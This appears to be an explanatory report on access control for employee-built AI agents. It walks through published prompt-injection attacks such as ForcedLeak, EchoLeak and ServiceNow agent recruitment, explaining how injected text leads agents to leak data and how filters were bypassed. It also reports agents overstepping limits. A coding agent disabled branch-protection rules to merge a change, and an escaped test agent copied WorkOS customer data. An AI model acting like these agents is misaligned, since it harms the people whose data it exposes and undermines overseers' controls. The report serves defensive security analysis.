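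By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who starts the interaction. Here that person was an administrator, so the instructions ran with administrator access. Running an agent with the user's credentials keeps the user within their own permissions, but the author of a ticket can still benefit from those permissions. An agent with Maya's credentials would have been safer if Maya had less access than the administrator.

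ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Costello agreed it wasn't a bug in the AI and blamed default settings that let agents find and recruit one another. AppOmni recommends requiring a person's approval before agents change records or send email, and separating agents so that a harmless one can't call on a powerful one.

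### Salesforce's public forms

Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building agents, had two vulnerabilities involving the forms companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. Noma Security named the first ForcedLeak. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison (2025) explains that an attacker could submit an enquiry containing instructions and wait for an employee to ask the agent about it. The agent could then leak other potential customers' email addresses through an image in its answer.

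Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the first vulnerability a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce responded by limiting where agents could send their output and by securing an expired web domain that attackers could have exploited. In the second vulnerability, which Capsule reported in 2026 along with ShareLeak, the agent returned customer data by email. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, says Salesforce fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default when agents send email.

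It is less clear whose permissions the Agentforce agents used. In both cases, though, text about one potential customer could lead the agent to disclose data about others, so the agent had more access to customer records than the task required. The table compares the demonstrations.

| Demonstration | Who supplied the text | What set the extent of the harm | How data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's customer service agent | Anyone who emailed the inbox | Almost certainly the creator's credentials, with an overbroad tool | Email |
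| ShareLeak | Someone filling in a form | Probably the creator's credentials | Email |
| Tenable's travel agent | The agent's user | Overbroad tools on a stored connection | The agent's reply |
| EchoLeak | Anyone who emailed an employee | The user's credentials | An image in the answer |
| Notion 3.0 | The author of a PDF | Probably the user's credentials | Web search |
| ServiceNow | A user with few permissions | The user's credentials, in this case an administrator's | A ticket the attacker could read; email |
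| ForcedLeak | Someone filling in a public form | Overbroad access to customer records | An image in the answer |
| Second Agentforce flaw | Someone filling in a public form | Overbroad access to customer records | Email |

Blocking creator credentials would therefore have prevented at most three of these attacks. Such credentials may still be a larger part of the problem in practice than this count suggests, because researchers can easily test a vendor's ready-made assistant but usually can't access agents that employees have built inside other companies.

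### What filters and monitoring are meant to stop

Many platforms check incoming text for injected instructions. Salesforce describes a model that estimates how likely a prompt is to be an injection, so the system can intervene before the prompt reaches an agent. Microsoft already had a filter of this kind when Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, an attack that got past it. ServiceNow's injection protection was on throughout AppOmni's tests.

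Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in security. An attacker can keep trying. If a filter had a 95% chance of catching each email, independently of the others, someone who sent 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent. Blocked emails might alert the security team, but they might also teach the attacker which wordings to avoid.

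Notion's *Custom Agents security features* warns that smaller models tend to be more susceptible to malicious instructions, and recommends larger ones for sensitive data or outside content. A creator who picks a small model to save money may make injection easier without realising it.

Other checks try to stop data from leaving. Willison observes that vendors usually fix a published attack this way, so the model may still follow malicious instructions but has nowhere to send what it finds. Notion's Custom Agents now ask for confirmation before opening an external link that they generated and that wasn't in the original prompt. This might have stopped the 2025 demonstration if the person asked to confirm had recognised that something was wrong.

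Link checks can't help when data leaves by another route. Zenity's agent used an email tool it needed for its work, and the ServiceNow agent copied the text into a ticket. Lists of approved web addresses can also fail if an attacker misuses a service on the list, as happened with EchoLeak. Willison adds that vendors can't protect people who combine tools from different sources, because the combination may let data leave by a route that no single vendor controls.

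Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* says that a running Copilot Studio agent can't change its own logic or give itself new tools unless someone republishes it. An attacker therefore can't use injected text to add a tool that forwards data elsewhere, but Zenity's attack needed only the tools the agent already had.

Microsoft also sells Agent 365, which monitors agents for signs of injection or tool misuse. In Microsoft's example, the security team sees an agent open a sensitive document and restricts it before any harm occurs. Zenity's agent sent its data within seconds, which would leave a person little time to step in. Monitoring without an automatic block may do more to prevent a second theft than the first. AppOmni's monitoring product looks for agents whose actions no longer fit their original task, which could catch an agent that was supposed to categorise a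 ticket but started copying another one.

Schneier argues that no existing AI agent is secure against these attacks. The vendors don't claim their filters catch everything, and they also advise customers to limit what agents can reach. Microsoft recommends clear identities and narrow permissions. Notion recommends creating separate agents with minimal access for specific purposes. Its reason is that an agent can't pass on content it can't access, which remains true even if every filter fails.

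Even with access to only the 12 contracts, Maya's agent might follow instructions hidden in the cleaning company's PDF and reveal what other suppliers charge.

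## What has been recorded in real use

Researchers staged the attacks on Copilot Studio using agents they had built themselves. As of early December 2026, no organisation appears to have publicly confirmed that an employee-built agent exposed or changed real data through its creator's access. But *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) cites Microsoft data showing that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents made with low-code or no-code tools.

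### Confirmed incidents

Bargury told John that Zenity has seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. Customers pay Zenity to monitor their agents, so he is well placed to know but also has a reason to stress the problem. He named no company, date or type of data.

In the statement, Bargury also doesn't say whose credentials the agents used. The hypothetical example in the title of John's article shows why this matters. An employee asks Microsoft's Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that she is about to lose her job. Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to see, so in a real case she would have seen the file through her own access, not someone else's. The company would have given her that access, probably by sharing a folder too widely.

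In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat had summarised emails labelled confidential, despite policies that should have stopped it. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the error did not give anyone a colleague's access.

A closer case happened at WorkOS, which sells sign-in and access-control software. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), an intruder got into an internal tool on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. Sales and marketing teams used the tool to look up customer accounts. The exposed data included business contact details, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations.

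The intruder was an AI agent that belonged to a security researcher and had escaped from a test environment. The researcher came forward and confirmed deleting the data. WorkOS doesn't describe its own tool as an agent or say who built it. The company blames the exposure on public access from the internet, a predictable credential meant for development, missing request limits, and weak monitoring.

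Permissions inherited from a creator's account were therefore not a reported cause. But the tool was still a confused deputy, because it queried the company's customer database for an intruder who had no access of their own. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger safeguards but hadn't yet moved this one.

WorkOS discovered the intrusion when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. Heavy use also exposed Jane's customer-care app. That app is still the closest published match for permission inheritance, although it had no language model and Bargury changed some details. If Ben asked Maya's agent for one salary file, he wouldn't create enough traffic to be noticed this way.

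One larger collection of incidents, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. It covers enterprise AI systems in general, not just low-code agents. Such damage can also occur without anyone gaining another person's access, as when an agent with excessive permissions mistakenly deletes its own user's database.

### The Power Apps exposure of 2021

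The best-documented data exposure from a low-code default happened before these agents existed. Power Apps portals, a Microsoft tool for building public websites on top of a business database, let creators publish a list of records as a feed for other software to read. A separate setting, table permissions, controlled who could read the records, and it was off by default. If a creator turned on the feed and changed nothing else, anyone on the internet could read the list.

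The security company UpGuard found one of these feeds in May 2021 and searched for others. It reported in *By Design* (2021) that 47 organisations, including American Airlines, Ford, Microsoft and several public bodies, had left 38 million records publicly readable. The records included COVID-19 contact-tracing data, vaccination appointments and job applicants' Social Security numbers. UpGuard's findings don't establish that anyone stole the data.

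Microsoft at first closed UpGuard's report because the portals were working as designed. Microsoft's documentation explained the setting, but UpGuard argued that when so many customers make the same mistake, the vendor should change the product. Microsoft then turned on table permissions by default for new portals and released a tool that finds lists open to anonymous visitors.

Inherited permissions weren't the cause here either, because the portals gave the records to anyone who requested them, without using an employee's account. The similarity is in the default setting. Dozens of organisations independently made the same mistake, including the company that wrote the documentation.

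UpGuard could also count the exposed portals because they were on the public internet. Nobody outside a company can make a similar count of agents that answer questions in its internal chat.

### Why cases may go unreported

Companies may not notice when an agent gives someone the wrong file, because the log may show only the name of the agent's creator. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), 68% of organisations can't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

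The people involved have little reason to speak up. Ben may not know that he shouldn't have received the answer, and Maya would be reporting her own mistake. Often nobody else is responsible for checking. Computing's *UK workers say AI agents are 'unreliable'* describes a survey in which 26% of companies let staff build agents without approval and only 9% reviewed tools employees had created. Asked who is accountable when an agent fails, 39% of workers said nobody was or that they didn't know.

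A company that discovers an AI agent has exposed confidential information may have to tell only a few outsiders. In *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds*, Tilo (2026) quotes Nate Botelho, founder of Temper and Forge, who says such an exposure can lead to contractual duties to notify others, privacy concerns, damage to the company's reputation and questions from its insurer. The company can notify clients and insurers privately, and the risk to its reputation gives it a reason not to make the exposure public.

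The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports on a poll of 685 chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's technology, in eight countries. Of these, 31% had seen an AI agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. In the UK, the figure was 53%. This counts against the possibility that few agents have done serious harm, though the finding is about AI agents in general, not specifically those that non-developers build with low-code tools. The Harris Poll ran the survey for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI.

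If 31% is the share of the whole sample, about 212 executives had seen such an incident, far more than the number of companies that have described one publicly. This is decent evidence that companies don't disclose most agent incidents. The poll is weak evidence that inherited access causes many of them, because breaking policy could mean anything from leaking salaries to offering a customer the wrong discount.

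### What workers told Clutch

The survey most directly about employee-built agents comes from Clutch, a website where businesses find and review service providers, including software developers. According to Tilo, Clutch surveyed more than 1,100 full-time workers in September 2026. Several of the percentages describe only some of these workers, and for a few it isn't clear which workers. The table converts the percentages to shares of everyone surveyed.

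| What workers reported | Clutch's figure | Who the figure describes | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to build an agent | 64% | Everyone | 64% |
| Succeeded | 95% | Those who tried | 61% |
| Agent had access to company data | 91% | Those who succeeded | 55% |
| Agent had access to employee or HR data | 49% | Those who succeeded, or only those whose agent had company data | 27–30% |
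| Agent sent something it shouldn't have | 49% | Probably those who succeeded, or only those who had a problem | 28–30% |
| Agent deleted or changed something it shouldn't have | 42% | Probably the same group as for unwanted messages | 24–26% |

The uncertainty about who answered makes little difference to the last two rows, because 95% of workers reported some problem with their agent. Tilo doesn't explain how Clutch recruited the workers, which matters more. Nearly two-thirds had tried to build an agent, which seems high for a group of full-time workers that should include nurses, drivers and shop staff. Clutch probably reached mostly office workers, or people already interested in AI. Its percentages may describe those people fairly well, but they aren't reliable for the whole workforce.

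The figure for unwanted messages also seems high given how workers used their agents. It shows that 49% reported that their agent had sent something it shouldn't have, such as an email or message. Only 20% used theirs to draft email or manage an inbox, while 83% used them to write, edit or summarise. Some agents may send messages as part of other work, such as a weekly report. Some workers may also have counted a bad draft, or an answer in the chat window, as something the agent sent.

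Even if every answer is accurate, these figures don't distinguish agents that only their creators use from agents that have been shared. If an agent sends a clumsy email from its creator's mailbox to her client, it has made a mistake with her access, but nobody else has used that access. The 49% figure for HR data has the same limitation, and some of those workers may be in HR and entitled to connect that data.

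The survey is better evidence of how much creators think they know. In it, 74% were sure they knew exactly what data their agents could reach. Clutch notes that an agent connected to several systems may reach more than its creator realises, but the company didn't check the workers' answers against their agents' settings. Even a creator who knows exactly what her agent can read may not realise that everyone who uses it can get the same data.

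### What organisations told the Cloud Security Alliance

The Cloud Security Alliance and Aembit, which sells identity and access controls for software and AI agents, surveyed organisations about credentials. Only 18% of respondents based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. Respondents more often based it on preset rules, the permissions of the person making the request, or a shared account.

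This suggests that agents with their own carefully chosen permissions, like the one limited to Maya's 12 contract files, are unusual. It doesn't show how many agents run as their creator, because some use the permissions of the person making the request instead, and a shared account could be either a creator's or a service account.

Other results are opinions about risk. Nearly three-quarters of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, and 79% agreed that agents create new routes to data that are hard to monitor. Respondents with direct experience may well be right about both. Most respondents (81%) also agreed that someone could manipulate an agent into revealing credentials, but this shows only that they believe it could happen.

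### What security products detect

Security software vendors collect data automatically, so their figures don't depend on what people remember or admit. But the figures cover only paying customers, and each vendor decides what counts as a risk.

*Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports figures from one such company, Pluto Security. CyberSecTools' product directory entry, *Pluto*, describes the company's product as a platform for governing how employees use AI development and builder tools. In September and October 2026, Pluto recorded 74,037 findings that it rated medium risk or higher in AI conversations. Of these, 55% were tool misuse, in which an agent used tools it legitimately had in ways that put data or systems at risk. Under 1% were prompt injections that hijacked an agent's goal.

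In one case, a developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project, but the project's protection rules blocked the merge. The agent turned the rules off, merged the change and turned them back on. No attacker was involved, and the agent had permission for every step, including turning off the rules, which the task shouldn't have required.

Pluto's percentages are shares of findings, so they don't show what share of conversations had problems or how much harm resulted. A single injected email can do more damage than hundreds of careless shortcuts. Zenity's test agent, for example, handed over an entire employee file. Pluto may also miss some injections, since a successful one can look like ordinary tool misuse. Still, the gap between 55% and under 1% is wide enough to suggest that excess access causes trouble far more often than outsiders do in daily use.

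The result is harder to apply to low-code agents. Pluto's data covers AI conversations broadly, and much of it comes from coding agents. In the median organisation that Pluto monitors, 55% of the people running coding agents aren't developers. But Yotam Perkal, Pluto's director of security research, told Zorz that the company hadn't broken down its findings by role, so the data can't show whether people without a programming background take more risks.

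In September, Pluto's automated ratings put 10.6% of sessions that built automations or agents at medium risk or higher, compared with 10.2% of sessions that wrote code and 3.2% of sessions that produced other things, such as documents. Perkal concludes that risk depends more on what people build than on who builds it. That is plausible, but without a breakdown by role, Pluto can't rule out that the two are correlated.

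These ratings cover the session in which someone built an agent, not the months when colleagues use it. A product that looks for misbehaviour probably wouldn't flag Maya's agent for answering Ben's question, because she designed it to do that.

Pluto reports that 94% of organisations with heavy agent use had at least one session in which the agent could run commands without asking permission. It defines heavy use as 1,000 or more sessions a month that report a permission setting. The practice is therefore widespread across these organisations, but it may be quite rare within each of them. Even if only 0.3% of sessions ran this way, an organisation with 1,000 sessions would have about a 95% chance of at least one (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, if sessions are independent).

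The vendor BeyondTrust (2026) reports that the number of AI agents in the companies it studied grew by 466.7% in a year. The figure comes from a BeyondTrust product that finds accounts with risky privileges, which the company advertises in the same announcement.

BeyondTrust reports growth of 466.7% but doesn't give the number of agents, so the increase could have started from a handful of agents or from thousands. Some of it could also come from new customers or from the product getting better at recognising agents. The figure isn't limited to low-code agents, since BeyondTrust attributes the growth partly to coding assistants and to AI features inside other business software.

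BeyondTrust's less precise findings are more useful here. Some organisations had well over 1,000 agents, many of them unknown to the security team. Employees had often deployed these unknown agents through low-code platforms. In many of the companies, BeyondTrust also found agents with privileges comparable to an administrator's. It doesn't say how many of those agents inherited their privileges from a creator, but an agent that an administrator built with her own credentials would have such privileges.

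### How much of their access people use

Two security companies, Oso and Cyera, tried to measure how many permissions people hold but don't use. Oso sells a product that narrows agents' permissions, and Cyera sells one that protects company data from misuse by people and AI, according to Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026). Both would benefit if companies worried more about unused access.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, workers used 4% of their permissions. Much of the unused access was to applications that people never opened, so the 4% figure does not measure how much access the average employee needs to do her job. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days. Those who were active used 17% of their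 permissions.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If every worker held the same number of permissions and 4% of workers used 17% of theirs, total use would be about 0.7%, not 4%. Both published figures can be right if active workers hold around a quarter of all permissions, or if a few busy applications raise the total.

For an agent like Maya's, 17% is the more relevant figure, because creators usually connect services they work in, such as their own mailbox or document store. On this measure, a typical active worker who lends an agent her access to an application gives it about five unused permissions for every one she has used in the past three months.

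Even this may understate the excess in a document store. Oso counts a permission as used if the worker exercises it once, so Maya's permission to read files would count as fully used if she opened one of her 1,200 files. Oso also counted individual records of sensitive data, and workers had opened 9% of those they could reach.

Oso reports that 31% of workers can change or delete sensitive data, and 13% can reach regulated data such as health or financial records. Cyera's article applies the 31% figure to regulated data, which can't be right if only 13% of workers can reach it.

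The companies in the sample already pay for tools that manage access, and Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, argues that the average company is almost certainly worse. That may be true, but it can't be established from this sample. The 90-day window also makes some necessary access look unnecessary, such as permissions someone uses only to close the accounts each December or renew contracts every spring.

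Oso and Cyera measured how people use their access, not how agents do. Both warn that an agent would use everything it inherited, and Oso contrasts the 9% of records that people open with 100% for an agent, a comparison it labels illustrative. An agent that answers questions about supplier contracts has no reason to open every file its creator can, and usually won't. The unused files matter when a colleague's question, an injected instruction or the model's own mistake leads the agent to open one.

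## Passing on the user's authority

If Maya's agent ran with Ben's access, he couldn't use it to do things that she is allowed to do and he isn't. The agent could ask Ben to sign in to every service it uses. It could also use the sign-in he has already completed to get access to other services in his name, which developers call an on-behalf-of exchange.

### From a sign-in to a file

When Ben signs in to the chat tool, the agent's platform can't simply forward his token to the document store, because the store should reject a token meant for another service. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard, define a way for software to trade one token for another. If Ben asks about the cleaning contract, the exchange could go as follows:

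1. Ben signs in to the chat tool through his company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The chat tool receives a token that identifies him to the agent's platform.
2. The chat tool sends the platform this token along with Ben's question.
3. The platform presents Ben's token to the authorisation server, proves its own identity, and specifies which service it wants to reach and what it wants to do there.
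4. The server checks the token and the platform's identity, applies the company's rules and issues a new token in Ben's name. This one works only at the document store, covers only reading and soon expires.
5. The platform sends the new token to the store with its request. The store checks the token, then looks up whether Ben may open the contract.

Ben does not have permission, so the store refuses the request. It would also have refused if he had signed in himself, but here he saw no second sign-in prompt.

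In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute, whereas Bargury found low-code platforms relying on tokens that lasted twelve months. If the platform didn't have to prove its identity in step 3, anyone who had stolen Ben's first token could trade it for access to other services.

A platform can still request more access than an agent needs. If one request covers several services, every scope in it applies to all of them. Suppose an agent needs to read files in the document store and delete old drafts from a mailbox. A single request for both would produce a token that can read and delete in both places, so the platform should make two requests, one for each service.

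The platform can exchange the tokens without involving the language model. If it does so and keeps the tokens away from the model, hidden instructions in a supplier's PDF might change which file the agent requests, but not whose permissions the store checks.

### Impersonation and delegation

The token the platform gets for Ben may identify only him, or both him and the agent. Jones and colleagues call the first case impersonation, because the document store can't tell the agent from Ben. In the second case, delegation, the token identifies Ben as the person the agent is acting for and the agent as the one acting.

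By this definition, an agent that uses Maya's stored token is impersonating Maya. This is riskier than impersonating Ben because Maya didn't make the request and may not know about it.

If the platform presents only Ben's token to the authorisation server, it can get only an impersonation token. To get a delegation token, it also has to present a token that identifies the agent. Ben's token can list who may act for him, so the server can refuse agents that aren't on the list.

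Delegation makes the log more useful, since an investigator can see that Ben's agent, rather than Ben himself, opened a file. A service can also set stricter rules for agents, such as letting Ben delete a file but refusing when an agent tries to do it for him.

Naming the agent doesn't limit what it can access, though. A delegation token that covers everything Ben can read would still give the agent access to all 200 of his files. Jones and colleagues suggest narrow scopes and short lifetimes for both kinds of token.

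Services also have to recognise the agent's name in the token and know how to use it. McGuinness (2026) writes in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards supply the parts needed to record delegation, but no consistent way to record who is acting for whom or whether the actor is a person or an agent. One company's service may therefore overlook what another company's software recorded.

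### What Entra Agent ID adds

Delegation requires the agent to have an identity that a token can include. Microsoft provides one through Entra Agent ID. According to Microsoft, each agent identity has its own identifier but no password or key. A blueprint, which is a template for agents of the same kind, holds the credentials and obtains tokens for them.

Microsoft's exchange follows much the same steps as the 2020 standard but uses a different request format. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* explains that Entra needs a token from the user's sign-in and another that the blueprint has obtained for the agent. Before issuing a token for the document store, Entra checks that the user's token is meant for this blueprint and that the agent belongs to it.

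Microsoft describes three kinds of token that an agent may end up with:

| How the agent acts | Whose account the token is for | Who the token shows acting | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a signed-in user | The user's | The agent | The user's, within the limits granted to the agent |
| As itself | The agent's | The agent | The agent's |
| Through its own user account | The agent's user account | The agent | That account's |

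The agent's user account is for systems that accept only user accounts. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* says such an account can have a mailbox, file storage and a place in the organisational chart. It can also join groups, so it could accumulate access much as an employee does.

According to the software company Simform, every new agent in Copilot Studio has needed an Entra Agent ID since July 2026. But Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* says this doesn't change how an agent authenticates. Maya's agent would have its own identity, with Maya as its sponsor, but its document tool would still use whichever credentials she had chosen.

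Administrators mainly gain a better view of what agents can do. When Maya publishes her agent, Copilot Studio adds the agent's connectors to its entry in Entra. If she has added only individual actions from a connector, the entry lists just those actions. The permissions Microsoft describes would show an administrator that the agent can use SharePoint, but not which files it can open or whose account it uses. They also leave out MCP servers and custom connectors, so an administrator wouldn't see the tool that Microsoft's imagined help desk agent used to query customer records.

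Administrators can also set conditions on an agent's access to a connector, such as which network it must use. So far, Microsoft enforces these conditions only when the agent runs in Teams.

Blueprints let administrators disable every agent of one kind or revoke a permission from all of them at once. Microsoft gives the example of a company with a separate sales assistant for each sales team. These controls are less useful in Copilot Studio because Microsoft uses a single blueprint for all the app-based agents a company builds there. Disabling agents through that blueprint would presumably turn off Maya's contracts agent along with all the company's other app-based agents.

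However well an agent's identity is managed, a service can check whether the user is entitled to an answer only if it also receives the user's identity. In the salary example from Siu and colleagues, identifying the agent that queried the HR database wouldn't reveal that the user isn't allowed to see salaries. When an agent acts as itself, Microsoft's token doesn't identify a user, so the document store could identify the agent but couldn't tell Ben from the head of purchasing.

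### Permission to use a tool on a particular record

The document store checks permissions file by file, but some tools that agents use have no such check. For instance, the lookup tool in Tenable's travel agent returned any reservation to anyone who asked. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether the software that runs an agent would prevent this.

The study covered the public code of three products for developers: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. When a model chooses a tool, it fills in details such as an account number or an amount. The study looked at whether, by default, anything checks those details against fixed rules before the tool runs.

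In all three products, developers can control which tools an agent has, but by default none of the products checks whether a particular call is allowed. They may check that the details are in the right format, but a correctly formatted account number passes that check no matter whose account it is.

To demonstrate the problem, Mellafe Zuvic built a simulated merchant system and used a fixed instruction in place of a manipulated model's output. LangChain's default code carried out the instruction and changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate, a checking program written for the study, blocked the same instruction because the new account wasn't on the merchant's approved list.

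ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. In a further test, an attacking model kept trying for 40 rounds, using the reason for each failed request to revise the next. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised requests. In another test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show that it wouldn't interfere with ordinary work.

The finding about the three products is fairly strong, because anyone can read the code that Mellafe Zuvic examined. It concerns their default behaviour, and developers can add their own checks. The study didn't test low-code platforms, where a creator usually has to rely on the checks the platform offers, such as OpenAI's action constraints.

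How much a missing check matters depends partly on how often models attempt forbidden actions. Mellafe Zuvic also reports a test of 27 models in which injected text presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. These figures come from a test environment and count attempts, not successful attacks. The cheaper group included GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024, so newer small models may do better.

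Even if Maya's agent has permission to use a tool that reads files, whether it may read a particular file for Ben depends on the file and on who is asking. ScopeGate, as published, compares the details of a call with a list that the operator sets for each tool. If the list contained the 12 contracts, ScopeGate would block the other 1,188 files, but Ben could still get the seven contracts he isn't allowed to open, unless the company loaded a separate list for him. A token in Ben's name would block those seven but still let the agent read his unrelated files.

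### When one agent calls another

Agents can also hand work to other agents. Suppose Maya's agent uses a second agent to summarise a contract. If Maya's agent passes on its own token, the second agent can open every file that Maya's agent can, even though it needs only the contract.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, simulated one agent calling another to do a small part of a task, in a system with 8,100 possible actions. In each of 2,000 random scenarios, an attacker controlled the called agent. If the calling agent had passed on its own token, the attacker could perform all 8,100 actions. If the called agent instead received a new token that covered only its part of the task, the attacker could perform 1.5 actions on average.

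The 8,100 figure comes from the simulation's design, which gave the first agent a token covering everything. It doesn't measure how much access agents pass on in real companies. The more useful result is that the narrower token's reach depends on the size of the task, so it wouldn't grow as the company added files and services. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls agents' access.

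They also found that three products for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) don't narrow an agent's authority by default. They tested LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. Of the three, Mellafe Zuvic's study covered only LangGraph, and its finding agrees with theirs.

A different problem arises when an agent hands a task to another agent with more access. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to ask a finance agent to make a payment. The payment service accepts the request because the first agent doesn't pass on the user's read-only limit and the finance agent has a valid credential for making payments.

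Narrowing the first agent's token wouldn't help here, because the finance agent uses its own credential. The same could happen with low-code agents. Even if Maya's agent used only Ben's access, it might call an agent that a colleague in finance had built with her own credentials. Ben could then reach some of that colleague's data through the two agents, even though she hadn't shared anything with him.

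A token can record the whole chain from Ben to Maya's agent to the finance agent. According to Jones and colleagues, however, a service must consider only the user and the current agent when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier agents in the chain are there for information. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that recording a chain doesn't reduce what anyone in it can do. Muruaga proposes that software outside the model should calculate each agent's authority. In simplified form, the rule is

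Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ∩ Nᵢ

where Sᵢ is what the agent at step i may reach, Sᵢ₋₁ is what the person or agent before it may reach, and Nᵢ is what the agent's role requires. No agent can gain access through a handover, because each set lies within the one before it.

Suppose Ben can open 200 files, including five supplier contracts, and asks for a summary of one of those contracts. Maya's agent needs the 12 contracts but gets only the five Ben can open. The agent that writes the summary gets only the one file it needs. If the full rule also covered payments, the finance agent would get no permission to make them, because Ben has none to pass on.

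Authority can also outlast the task. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a working token after the user has cancelled. Token exchange alone doesn't prevent this, because cancelling the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens obtained with it. In the DelegateGuard system, cancelling one grant of authority cancels every grant that came from it.

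That could be too drastic for an agent that several people share. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that keeps access to a shared agent open as long as someone else's authorisation still covers it.

### Sign-ins, absent users and consent screens

The checks take computers almost no time, about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision in Dantuluri and Sundi's measurements. Passing on the user's authority takes more effort from people, starting with the sign-ins. If Maya's agent uses three services and has 20 users, she can connect it through her own accounts with three sign-ins, but connecting it through each user's accounts might take 60. Each user also needs an account with every service, and Duffy's colleagues didn't have ServiceNow accounts.

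Microsoft says that when administrators block creator credentials, some channels can use single sign-on and caching, which should reduce the number of prompts. Without that reduction, people may look for ways to avoid the prompts. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking for approval too often tires users and leads them to grant broad permissions that the system remembers.

An on-behalf-of exchange also has to start with the user's sign-in, but it can continue a run after the user leaves, because both the 2020 standard and Microsoft allow refresh tokens for this purpose.

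However, a refresh token is itself a stored credential. If someone manipulated the agent while Ben wasn't there to notice, it could still use his access. For scheduled tasks, Microsoft again recommends giving the agent its own identity.

Sign-in and consent screens also give attackers something to imitate. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) showed that an attacker could use a Copilot Studio agent's sign-in to get people to approve a malicious app. The more often legitimate agents ask people to sign in, the less likely people are to question a malicious request.

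Entra avoids some of these screens because individual agent identities can't ask users for consent. An administrator has to approve their permissions in advance through the blueprint. In Copilot Studio, users may still see a consent prompt when they first use a connector. If Ben never saw such prompts, he would have more reason to distrust one that appeared, but he would also lose the chance to refuse an agent access to his files.

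## Limiting what an agent may do

On-behalf-of tokens limit an agent to its user's permissions, but other limits are needed to keep it within its task. Other limits are also needed for an agent that runs overnight, because it may have no user.

Suppose Maya builds a second agent to handle suppliers' invoices, which arrive in one folder of the document store. Every morning the agent reads the new invoices and drafts emails about them to the outside accounting firm that pays the company's bills. Maya checks each draft and sends it. The agent needs only to read that folder and save drafts addressed to one domain. If Maya connects her whole document store and mailbox instead, the agent can read 1,200 files, search her mail and write to anyone.

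### Narrowing the invoice agent

Maya could limit five things, and each leaves a gap that another limit has to cover.

| What to limit | Setting for the invoice agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | One that reads a file and one that saves a draft | The tools may accept any file or any recipient |
| Records and recipients | Files in the invoice folder; addresses at the accounting firm | A draft can contain anything from any invoice |
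| Data returned | Supplier, invoice number, amount and due date | Many small answers can add up to a large leak |
| Duration | Access only during the morning run | The model keeps what it has already read |
| Approval | Maya sends each draft herself | She may miss a mistake |

Leaving a tool out is a dependable limit because the model can't call a tool it doesn't have. Microsoft advises starting with no permissions and enabling each action explicitly. Connecting a whole account instead enables many actions at once. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of an assistant that summarises the open issues in one project on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but one common type of token would give it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every project its user can access.

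Removing a tool from an agent doesn't reduce what the access token permits, so some platforms also hide the token from the agent. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's product for doing this, and none of their 16 checks exposed a credential. They also rated threats with and without the product, on a scale that runs up to 25. The rating for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the rating for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because an agent that can't see its token can still delete files if the token allows it. Kenney and colleagues therefore also recommend separate accounts for reading and writing, and a list of permitted destinations.

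Maya should choose the invoice folder in the tool's settings, not just mention it in the agent's instructions, so that the model can pick only from the files inside it. The email tool itself should also check the recipient's domain before it saves a draft. OpenAI's action constraints can set limits like these, but Google's per-flow scopes can't limit access to a particular folder.

A tool that returns a whole invoice also gives the model the supplier's bank details and any text hidden in the document. Returning only four fields leaves less data to leak and less room for hidden instructions. The total amount of data returned also matters. Tenable's researchers collected several reservations through a tool that returned only one at a time. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such accumulation among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. Maya could cap the number of invoices per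 run, though she would need a higher cap at the end of the financial year.

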